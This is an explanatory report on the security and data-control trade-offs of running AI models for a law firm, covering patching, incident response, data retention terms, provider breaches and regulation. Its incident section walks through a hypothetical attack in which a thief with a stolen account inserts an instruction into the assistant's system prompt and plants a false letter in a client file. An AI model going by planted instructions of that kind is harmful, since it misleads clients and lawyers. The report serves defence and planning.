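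Attempted attacks can far outnumber break-ins, however. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on the PHP flaws in about a week, but only two succeeded against the company's own vulnerable test servers, both from one attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* cites data from Rapid7, which sells security services. In 2025, the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five. Officials may list a flaw well after the first attack, so these figures may overstate how long attackers take.

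Defenders are much slower. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days for patching exploited flaws. CyberScoop quotes a median of 43 days from Verizon, which also found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Even the lower median would have left a PaperCut server vulnerable for more than a month after the attacks began.

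In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest, warning that AI may further shorten the time they have. The tightest deadline is three days, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). Deadlines depend on whether outsiders can reach the flawed system, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them control of the system. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

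The directive does not bind a law firm, but the firm can easily use its method. A flaw in the firm's remote-access gateway that attackers are already using warrants a patch within hours if staff can manage it, since patching in three days would barely have beaten the PaperCut campaign. A flaw in the inference server is usually less urgent because only the application can reach the server. Patching the server does not change the model's weights, so a short test of logins, permissions and a few drafts is enough before the patch goes live.

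The firm also needs someone with the authority to disconnect a system, day or night, when no patch exists, which adds to the cost of running its own machines. After an urgent patch, staff should check whether anyone broke in before it was applied, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. CISA requires agencies to make this check in certain cases.

### An incident at the law firm

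ETSI requires developers and operators to write, test and maintain plans for managing incidents and recovering from them. A hypothetical attack on the law firm shows what such a plan must cover.

On Sunday evening, a property lawyer types a password and login code into a fake sign-in page, and a thief immediately uses both on the real one. The lawyer's account can propose changes to the assistant's system prompt. At 02:40 on Monday, the thief proposes "minor wording fixes", one of which tells the assistant to treat the newest letter in a file as the agreed position. The thief then saves a false letter, which records a higher rent, in a client's lease file. At 09:15 a colleague approves the change without reading it closely. The thief returns that night and asks the assistant 180 questions in six hours, the most allowed under the limit of 30 an hour.

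**Detection.** At 07:30 on Tuesday, the technology staff see an alert that the account opened 22 matters overnight. They telephone the lawyer instead of emailing, because the thief may be reading the lawyer's email, and learn that the lawyer was asleep when the matters were opened.

To contain the breach, staff suspend the account, end all its open sessions and cancel its tokens, because a new password alone might leave the thief logged in. They switch off the assistant for everyone, and the lawyers go back to searching files by hand. Before restarting any server, staff copy its logs and memory, since a restart would destroy some of the evidence.

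**Investigation.** The logs list every document the assistant fetched for the thief. Staff also check the file store's own log, because the thief could have opened files without using the assistant. They find Monday's edit in the record of instruction changes, and the request log shows that the assistant wrote 64 drafts using the edited instructions. The hash of the weights has not changed, so they do not need to replace the model. They also look for new forwarding rules in the lawyer's mailbox and for malware on the laptop.

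**Restoration.** The latest backup, from Monday night, contains both the altered prompt and the false letter, so restoring it would bring the attack back. Staff use the change log to find the last version from before 02:40 on Monday. They restore Friday's system prompt but not Friday's client files, because restoring those would erase a day of genuine work. They move the false letter to a secure evidence folder, then rebuild the search index and clear the caches so that the assistant cannot keep retrieving it. They repeat the security tests, then reopen the assistant to a small group first.

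Lawyers meanwhile check the 64 drafts. They have already sent 41, including one that concedes the higher rent. The lawyer responsible for that lease has to contact the client and the landlord's solicitor at once, before anyone signs.

UK and EU data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The firm will probably have to report before it has finished investigating. It should also tell each affected client which documents the thief opened, when, and what the firm does not yet know. A client in a negotiation may want to change its position before the other side can use the information. If the firm had not logged the retrieved documents, it would have had to warn the clients of every matter the lawyer could open, perhaps 400 of them.

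### Whether human approval works

The colleague who approved the "minor wording fixes" could have stopped much of this attack on Monday morning. Human approval is most useful for actions that are rare, harmful if wrong and hard to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they cite no evidence on how carefully people check requests after they have already reviewed many.

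Evidence from other fields is discouraging. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. Some overrides were sensible, because many alerts did not matter for the patient concerned, but people who are usually right to dismiss a warning will get into the habit of dismissing it.

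The warning's design may matter a good deal. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's. Neither study involved AI agents, and lawyers who are professionally liable for a letter may read it more carefully than someone trying to open a website reads a browser warning.

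Even so, the rarity of attacks makes them hard for the law firm's lawyers to catch. If 300 lawyers each review ten drafts a day, they review about 60,000 a month. If one of those each month is the result of an attack, the average lawyer would see a malicious draft once in 25 years, and the harmless drafts in between would teach them to expect that drafts are safe.

Asking for fewer approvals would help. For example, a law firm's assistant can search within a matter without permission, so the lawyer can focus on reviewing letters that leave the firm. The approval screen should show the action itself. For a change to the system prompt, it should show the old and new text side by side instead of the proposer's description. For an agent's action, ordinary software, not the model, should display the real recipient and contents, because a model that has been fooled may describe them wrongly.

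The firm can also test its approvers by occasionally submitting a harmful instruction change that the software will never apply, and counting how many of them reject it. If half miss it, the firm should not use their approval to justify giving the assistant powers it would otherwise withhold.

### Retiring the assistant

The firm will eventually replace the assistant, and a client may ask it to delete the client's data before then. When an organisation decommissions a model or system, ETSI requires it to involve the data custodians and securely delete the applicable data and configuration details. The standard does not list the places where these may be stored, and there are more than most firms would expect.

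| Place | What may remain | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Passages from client files, and lists of numbers representing their meaning | Delete the whole index, including the numbers |
| Caches | Recent requests, documents and answers, kept to save time | Clear them and restart the servers |
| Logs | Questions, drafts and document names, sometimes copied to monitoring tools | Delete them when the retention period ends |
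| Mailboxes | Drafts that nobody sent | Move any that belong on the client's file; delete the rest |
| Test machines and laptops | Real files that someone copied while fixing a fault | Search for them and delete them |
| Outside providers | Emails, and log extracts attached to support requests | Ask for deletion and written confirmation |
| Backups | Older copies of everything above | Set an expiry date, or destroy the encryption keys |
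| Weights | Traces of any client file used in fine-tuning | Delete every copy of the fine-tuned model |

The client files themselves usually stay, since the firm has its own duties to keep them for some years. The custodians should decide what the firm must keep before anyone deletes anything. Staff should also cancel the assistant's tokens, its access to the mailbox relay and its firewall entries, because a forgotten token can still give access to client files after the assistant is retired.

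If a server fails six months after the firm deletes data, and staff restore a backup made before the deletion, the data returns. The firm should keep a list of what it has deleted, using reference numbers instead of client details, and repeat those deletions after any restoration.

Weights are the hardest to clean, because deleting a training file leaves the numbers calculated from it unchanged. During training, a program repeatedly applies a rule of roughly this form:

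new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient is a list of numbers showing how the model's error on the current examples would change if each weight increased slightly. Suppose a client's lease is among the examples at step 10 of 1,000. It shifts the weights a little, and the program calculates the remaining 990 gradients from weights affected by that shift. Subtracting the change made at step 10 after training ends would not remove the lease's effect, because the later steps would also have been different without the lease.

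The reliable remedy is to retrain without the lease, starting from a copy of the weights saved before step 10. That may be affordable for a small fine-tuning run, but it is extremely expensive for a large model trained from scratch. Developers can instead try "unlearning", which usually means further training to suppress what the model learned from a file. This is cheaper, but traces of the lease may remain even if tests fail to extract it afterwards.

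The law firm avoids this problem because it fine-tuned its model only on blank templates. It can keep the retired model to compare with the next one. If it had trained on client files, it would have to find and delete every archived copy of the model, including those saved in case an update went wrong.

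## What counts as a closed AI environment?

The law firm's assistant runs in a closed environment, because only the firm's authorised users can access it. But people also call a model "closed" when its weights are secret, and they often assume that a closed environment has no connection to the outside world. These differences matter when a client asks who could have read a confidential memo.

### Closed models, closed environments and isolated networks

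A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private, though the public may still be able to use it. For example, anyone can open a ChatGPT account, but OpenAI does not publish the weights of the models it runs on.

The law firm has the opposite combination. Its model is open-weight. A stranger can download the original from the developer but cannot log in to the firm's assistant or open its client files. Inference does not change the weights, so no one can learn what the lawyers type by examining the public copy. An open-weight model can also end up serving the public, as happened on thousands of Ollama servers whose owners left them open to the internet.

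An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to outside systems. The law firm's network is not isolated, because the assistant contacts a login provider and an email provider. A firm can close an environment, which limits who can use the system, without isolating the network, which limits where data can travel.

### Sending one memo through seven arrangements

Suppose a partner has written a two-page memo that states the highest rent a client will pay, and wants a model to cut it to one page. The firm could allow this in seven ways, ordered roughly from least to most control for the firm.

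The partner could paste the memo into a personal account with a consumer chatbot. Depending on the user's settings, OpenAI may train models on such chats. Its authorised staff and contractors may read them to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google keeps chats with its consumer assistant for 18 months by default. If a person has reviewed a chat, Google keeps that copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but a memo with the client's name in it would still identify the client. Both companies tell users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

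A business account looks much the same on screen but comes with a different contract. OpenAI promises not to train on a ChatGPT Business customer's data. The memo is still stored on OpenAI's systems, and more people inside the firm may be able to read it. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a May 2026 update to OpenAI's business terms that lets a customer's administrators view, export and delete staff conversations. A firm that separates the teams acting for rival clients should decide who gets this administrator access.

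In the third arrangement, the firm obtains zero data retention, a provider's contractual promise not to store inputs and outputs after answering. The firm's own software usually sends the memo through the provider's API. Without this agreement, OpenAI normally keeps logs of API requests for up to 30 days, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit. Even with it, the provider's servers must read the memo to shorten it, and the firm cannot inspect the provider's disks to confirm that no copy remains.

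The fourth arrangement is a private connection to a model hosted by a cloud company. The model has an address inside the firm's cloud network, so the memo does not cross the public internet, and the firm can refuse connections from anywhere else. This is the first arrangement that clearly counts as a closed environment. A business account is a borderline case, because someone with a stolen password can log in from outside the firm's network.

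A private connection changes how the memo reaches the cloud company, but not what the company does with it. In a 2024 version of *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft promised that prompts sent to OpenAI models on its Azure cloud would not be available to OpenAI or other customers. But if Microsoft's software flags a possible violation, Microsoft may store a sample of the prompts and answers for its own reviewers. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, customers need approval to turn this off, and some types of deployment can process prompts outside the chosen region.

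The firm should also check whose terms apply. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon processes the data when a customer uses Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic processes it when the customer uses Claude through Microsoft Foundry. Google Cloud offers both arrangements.

Fifth, the firm could run an open-weight model on rented cloud machines. The model's developer then never receives the memo, and only the firm decides when the model changes. But the cloud operator still controls the physical machines, and disk encryption does not protect the memo while a machine is processing it. Unless the firm rents hardware designed to hide data even from the operator, it mostly relies on the operator's promise not to look.

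In the sixth arrangement, which the law firm uses, the same model runs on the firm's own machines. No cloud operator holds the memo, but if the assistant saves the shortened version in the partner's mailbox, that version goes to the firm's outside email provider.

In an air-gapped installation, the firm removes the remaining outside connections. The assistant can no longer read incoming email or save drafts in an outside mailbox, and the login system has to run on the isolated network. Staff carry the memo in on a checked storage device and carry the summary out, and new models arrive the same way.

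| Arrangement | Who can read the memo | Where copies remain | Who controls the weights and updates | What rests on contract | What rests on technical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | The partner; some of the provider's staff and contractors | The provider's systems, sometimes after the partner deletes the chat | The provider | Limits on staff access and training | The partner's login |
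| Business account | The partner; possibly the firm's administrators; some of the provider's staff | The provider's systems | The provider | No training by default; deletion on time; limits on staff access | Logins and administrators' settings |
| Zero data retention | The firm's users; the provider's staff only under an exception | The firm's systems; briefly, a provider's cache | The provider | No storage after the answer, with exceptions | The firm's software can avoid features that store data |
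| Private connection to a cloud-hosted model | The firm's users; reviewers if software flags the memo | The firm's systems; the provider's store if it flags or must retain the memo | The model's developer and the cloud company | Retention, region, and who else receives the data | A private route; no connections from outside the firm's network |
| Open-weight model in a rented cloud | The firm's users and administrators; cloud staff who broke the rules | Rented disks and backups | The firm | The operator's promise not to look | The firm's firewall, access checks and disk encryption |
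| Open-weight model on the firm's machines | The firm's users and administrators; the email provider if the memo reaches a mailbox | The firm's servers and backups; possibly a mailbox | The firm | The email and login providers' terms | The firm's firewall and access checks; locked server rooms |
| Air-gapped installation | People with access inside the gap | Machines inside the gap; devices that carried files across it | The firm, or the supplier if the model is commercial | The supplier's licence, if there is one | No network route out |

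The contract column still applies in the last row, because a firm that buys a commercial model still has a supplier. Providers' promises do not cover the firm's own administrators, who can also read the memo in most of these arrangements.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention is the hardest of these arrangements to judge by its name, because the list of exceptions is long and changes often. The terms below were current in November and early December 2026.

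Some features have to store data to work, and OpenAI's agreement excludes several of them, including uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs and its hosted agents. If the law firm's developer uploads the memo as a file instead of including its text in the request, OpenAI keeps the file until somebody deletes it. Anthropic's agreement has similar gaps, and the company warns customers not to rely on its API to block uncovered features. A programmer can therefore undo part of what the firm's lawyers negotiated by calling a different function. Anthropic's standard agreement also excludes its Excel product and the ordinary chat windows of its Team and Enterprise plans.

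Even when zero data retention covers a request, the provider can keep some data. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate calculations on its machines for up to 24 hours to answer similar requests faster. Anthropic keeps the results from the software that checks each request for misuse.

Abuse monitoring creates larger exceptions. If Anthropic's systems flag a session, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. The lease memo is unlikely to trigger this, but a criminal defence team's memo about how a client allegedly built a bomb might. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review. It can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice. It may then keep encrypted logs that its staff do not review unless the law requires it, or, only to investigate or prevent severe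 risks, it may let staff read content that its software has flagged.

Data retention also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models released since June 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, for which the company requires at least 30 days' retention by default. The rule applies on every platform, including private connections through Amazon or Google, although those two companies keep the retained data in their own environments. A firm's older zero-retention agreement might not cover the model its lawyers most want to use.

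Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the company has to store data because serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and a single request rarely shows that a thief is using a customer's credentials. This is a fair point, because the thief who asked the law firm's assistant 180 questions overnight could have made each one look like an ordinary lawyer's question.

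Both companies now offer or are introducing a compromise. Anthropic began rolling out its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in autumn 2026. They let a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for patterns and sends warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the content. Eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal work with zero retention until the system is ready for them, but Anthropic may withdraw that option.

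OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which software examines related requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. Zero-retention customers who use it must provide the storage.

These designs are an improvement for a firm that does not want its provider to hold client data. But the memo is still stored, and the firm has to protect it. The firm would be building up the same kind of sensitive archive as its own logs, but in a form that a provider's software can read.

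### What a court order did to deletion promises

Providers also make an exception for the law. In 2025, in a lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to keep content that it would normally have deleted within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero data retention. So a small law firm with a Team account was affected even though it paid for a business product.

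The court excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers from the order. Customers with zero data retention were better protected, because OpenAI had no stored content to preserve. The order's requirements ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI announced in October that it was still holding some data from April to September.

A deletion promise is weaker than a promise not to store, since a court can issue an order during the 30 days before deletion. The case does not prove that zero retention would survive every order. Anthropic's terms allow the company to keep data where the law requires, and a future court might try to make a provider start recording.

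### Commercial models on isolated networks

A firm can run a proprietary model, not only an open-weight one, on an isolated network. Google made its Gemini models generally available in air-gapped form on 27 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, explains that Google sells two versions. The air-gapped version is fully disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The "connected" version runs on the customer's own hardware but keeps a link to Google, which manages the software.

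Buyers could easily confuse the two versions, because both put Gemini inside the customer's building. Sambi quotes the head of Samsung SDS, a Korean technology company, praising Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud for factory maintenance and quality control, without specifying which version the company uses. Cirrascale, a cloud company, offers businesses both versions.

The air gap stops data from flowing to Google, but the customer is still bound by Google's contract. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, Google owns the rights in its models, including versions a customer has fine-tuned, although only that customer may use those versions. Unless Google operates the system, the customer must install each new software release within 30 days of notice. Customers must restrict who can copy the models, and Google may suspend use of the models after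 a breach of its security rules. When the subscription ends, customers must delete all copies of the software, and government customers must delete the models too. The law firm can keep its retired open-weight model to compare with a new one, but a government agency could not keep Gemini for that purpose after its contract ended.

Governments have been the most visible buyers. Google Cloud is authorised to run its air-gapped product for US Secret and Top Secret work. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX, NVIDIA, Reflection and Oracle (Breaking Defense, 2026). DW notes that Reflection makes open-source AI, so the agreements cover developers of both open and closed models.

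These networks are isolated from the public internet, but they connect many authorised users, and new software still has to get in. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that users of Maven, a military system from Palantir, had received newer versions of ChatGPT. She doesn't describe how those versions reached them.

The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a closed platform for unclassified work. An official told Vincent that the platform had no API, could not run inside an email inbox and did not let the official build agents. Work that took the official four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription.

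The Pentagon also remained dependent on its supplier despite the isolation. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, designated the company a supply chain risk and began replacing its models. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in September 2026 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company had made it.

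## What does a firm gain by closing its AI environment?

A firm with a closed AI environment has to trust fewer outsiders. The strongest argument for closure is that a provider cannot leak papers it never received, alter a model it does not run or withdraw a service the firm does not use. The firm can also tell a client or regulator exactly where confidential papers went. But a less strict arrangement, such as a business account or a contract for zero data retention, often brings the same benefit, so a firm should decide which benefits it needs before it buys servers.

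### How Samsung banned chatbots and later bought one

In spring 2023, Samsung Electronics employees pasted confidential material into ChatGPT. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, reports that one uploaded source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to get minutes written. Samsung restricted ChatGPT, then at the start of May banned staff from using such tools for work, under threat of dismissal. It soon clarified that the ban was temporary and promised to build its own tools for translating and summarising documents.

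Samsung had good reason to worry. OpenAI said at the time that it could train models on what people typed into ChatGPT, and it had announced a way to opt out only a week before the ban. No public evidence shows that ChatGPT gave Samsung's code to another user. But the code had left the company, and Samsung had little control over what happened to it.

In June 2026, Samsung gave ChatGPT to all its employees in Korea and to everyone in its consumer devices division worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026). It chose the Enterprise version, which AI News notes has controls over data protection and user access. This is a business account on OpenAI's machines, even though the 2023 leak looks like an argument for a fully closed system. Samsung plans to use ChatGPT in research and manufacturing as well as office work, but OpenAI does not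 say whether the most valuable secrets, such as chip designs, are off limits.

### Whether everything typed into an AI service trains the next model

Most AI accounts that a firm would buy today do not use what people type to train the provider's next model, though many people believe they do. That was a reasonable fear about ChatGPT in early 2023. Running a model leaves its weights unchanged, so to train on a memo, the provider would have to keep it, add it to a training set and train a later model on it. The table lists OpenAI's terms, and other providers set their own.

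| OpenAI account | May OpenAI train on the conversations? | Who controls this |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user has turned training off | Each user |
| Business (formerly Team), Enterprise and Edu | Not by default | The organisation |
| API | Not by default | The organisation |
| API with zero data retention | Not by default, and OpenAI normally has no stored text to train on | The organisation |

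The danger is that a lawyer will paste a client's memo into a personal account, where the firm can neither check nor change the setting that controls whether OpenAI may train on it. The least restrictive way to address this is therefore an ordinary business account, provided that the lawyers use it. The firm still has to rely on the contract, because it cannot inspect OpenAI's training data.

### What can happen to stored text

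A memo can cause trouble without training any model, because other people may get hold of the stored copy.

A 2025 court order in *The New York Times*'s copyright case made OpenAI keep text that it had promised to delete, except for customers with Enterprise or Edu accounts or zero data retention. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang oversaw the dispute over evidence, and Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* summarizes her rulings. OpenAI appealed, but a deal with the news outlets ended the order, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the outputs of certain accounts, along with data from before 26 September that did not come from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

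OpenAI could therefore erase a London firm's old chats but had to keep a New York firm's. In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the remaining data, and that it was not giving any to the newspaper or the court at the time. For most customers, the order meant only that their data was stored longer. That would still matter to a lawyer who has assured a client that a document no longer exists.

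Criminals are a more direct threat. Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 customers, and on 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a well-known criminal group stole billing information and secrets (the passwords and keys that let people and software log in to other systems). Later that month, intruders attacked an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines and used it to reach more customer data, including datasets.

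The damage spread to Fireworks' customers, and to their customers. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, found that the exposed data included some of its users' chats with its AI, as Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports. Many of those users had probably never heard of Fireworks. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, describes two other cases:

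- Uber had built a separate cloud environment for Fireworks to work in. The attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there, and Uber's alerts never went off.
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its agents' work. Those records contained other credentials, which led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace.

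Zero data retention would help with the first kind of loss, since thieves cannot take old chats that nobody kept. It would not have helped Uber, whose data sat in an environment that Fireworks was allowed to enter. For that problem, David advises limiting what each supplier's key can open and where it can be used from, sending the supplier as little data as possible, and practising cutting off its access quickly.

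A promise of zero retention is also hard to check. Over several months, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account, so the researchers could tell which prompt had leaked if anyone tried the keys. At least three providers showed signs of leaking customer data, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) attributes the leaks to attackers who stole prompts from the providers.

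OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests on to many such providers, responded in November by removing three of them. It also withdrew its zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each a provider's access point for a particular model, until they pass new checks. This suggests that customers should not rely much on the label alone, though it does not prove that all 125 were storing prompts.

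For the law firm's ordinary matters, zero retention with a well-established provider is probably enough. It would have kept the firm's chats out of the court order, and it limits what a thief can find. If one leaked memo could wreck a takeover, the firm should want no AI provider to receive the text. The least restrictive way to do this is to run an open-weight model on rented machines, or on the firm's own machines if it does not trust the cloud operator either. In both cases, the firm's own staff have to keep out criminals like those who got into Fireworks.

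### Control over versions, logs and terms

A firm that holds a model's weights decides when the model changes, while a firm that rents one through a versioned API can stay on the version it tested only until the provider retires that version.

The filters around a model can also change while a firm stays on one version. In June 2026, after the US government objected to a way of bypassing the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A lawyer checking a lease would rarely see this happen, but the firm's programmers could get answers from a different model even though they had changed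 nothing.

Vendors can also change their terms. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a mandatory 30-day retention period (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic admitted that the policy hurt it with customers. In June, a firm that had promised its clients zero retention had to choose between that promise and the newest model. A firm running an open-weight model does not face this choice.

A closed environment makes logs easier to get. With a ready-made chat product, the firm gets only the records that the provider chooses to export. But if the firm's own software sends each request to the provider's API, that software can keep a full log wherever the model runs.

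A law firm that uses an API account with a fixed model version and keeps its own logs has most of the control it needs from day to day. Holding the model's weights is worthwhile if the firm must keep one version for years, for example because it may have to explain to a court how the assistant produced a particular document.

### Losing access to a US model

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company complied by switching both models off for everyone that day. Anthropic later added that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government feared that attackers could use a bypass of the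 safeguards to find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws.

Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls this the first known case of the US using export control powers in this way. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 US companies and agencies regained access to Mythos in late June. Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days, once the government lifted the controls. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* links Fable's return to a new system of nationality checks, but Anthropic mentioned no such checks in its announcement and described access as global.

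Legion, one of the companies affected, is based in San Jose and makes software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June, it sued over the order. The Next Web (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A company seeking an urgent court order has a strong incentive to describe the harm in such terms. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

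*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Such a limit makes it hard for firms outside that group to plan around the next release, even though it doesn't take away a tool they already use.

The shutdown worried people in countries that depend on American AI. Two days after the order, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya argued in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that a domestic dispute in the US is enough to cut off British users. The UK had announced a £500 million fund for domestic AI, but the firm thought no British model could compete with Fable. It also warned that most contracts let a provider suspend its service to comply with regulation, so a customer may have no remedy.

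A closed environment does not necessarily solve this problem. Anthropic had to restore Fable on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds too, so a private connection to one of them would not have kept the model available. An open-weight model on the firm's own machines would have kept running, because nobody outside the firm could switch it off. Even then, the law firm's assistant would stop working if its outside login provider cut off the firm's access.

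Keeping a second model ready is much cheaper protection. A firm that had already tested its assistant with Opus 4.8 could have switched to it the same evening. A fallback from another company also protects against a dispute that affects all of Anthropic's models. To prepare for a wider US ban, the firm could keep a downloaded open-weight model in reserve.

The firm should check that its fallback is independent. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper published by Dubai's financial regulator, warns that a varied list of suppliers can hide reliance on the same models and infrastructure. For example, two legal research products from different companies might both stop working on the same day if both run on Claude.

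### What the law requires of a law firm

A law firm in England and Wales must keep its clients' affairs confidential unless the client consents or the law requires or permits disclosure. The Solicitors Regulation Authority also holds the firm accountable for work it carries out through others. These rules apply wherever the AI model runs and do not require the firm to own the hardware.

In *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), the American Bar Association advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into an AI tool that learns from its users. It says standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough. This advice is a strong reason to keep client papers out of a personal chatbot account, but a much weaker reason to avoid a business service that does not train on them.

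UK and EU data protection law applies when the papers contain personal data, as most client files do. The firm is normally the "controller", because it decides why and how to use the data. A provider that handles the data on the firm's behalf is a "processor". The firm must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees, and sign a contract that limits the processor to the firm's instructions. The firm also needs security that suits the risk, and legal safeguards if the data goes to certain countries.

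A business chatbot account usually comes with a data processing contract, but a lawyer's personal account does not. A firm that runs the model itself has one fewer data processor and less paperwork for transferring data abroad. It must still protect the data, and its outside email provider is still a data processor.

A business service with suitable terms is therefore usually the least restrictive arrangement that meets these duties. But a client can demand more than the law requires. If a contract forbids the firm from giving the client's papers to any AI provider, the firm must use its own model or do that client's work without one.

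### What regulators require of a bank

A bank has further duties because customers suffer if its services stop. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to protect data and to keep important services within set limits during plausible disruptions (Faegre Drinker, 2025). A bank that uses a rented model to screen payments for fraud needs a workable plan for screening them if the model becomes unavailable for 19 days, as Fable did.

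The FCA's most recent guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), is a collection of good and poor practices published on 19 October. Its main subjects are the treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins expects supervisors to look harder at how firms use AI, but the FCA still does not plan any AI-specific rules.

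The FCA's guidance does warn firms about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). That reliance is already widespread. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to a firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A ban on outside AI would therefore disrupt a large part of the industry.

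UK regulators have not required firms to close their AI environments. According to Addleshaw Goddard, their position is that existing rules, including those on outsourcing, already cover AI. In May 2026, a joint statement by the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury repeated that firms must manage the risks from outside suppliers but, as Freshfields notes, introduced no new requirements. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) reports that the FCA expects that firms will depend on such suppliers for AI. In its 2016 guidance on cloud outsourcing, the FCA found no fundamental reason why firms could not use cloud services, including public ones, within its rules.

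Some regulators elsewhere do restrict where data may be stored. Since 2018, for example, the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store payment data in India. A company can comply by renting machines in Mumbai, so the rule does not require on-premises AI. The clearest demand for isolated machines comes from governments' classified work, which few banks or law firms do.

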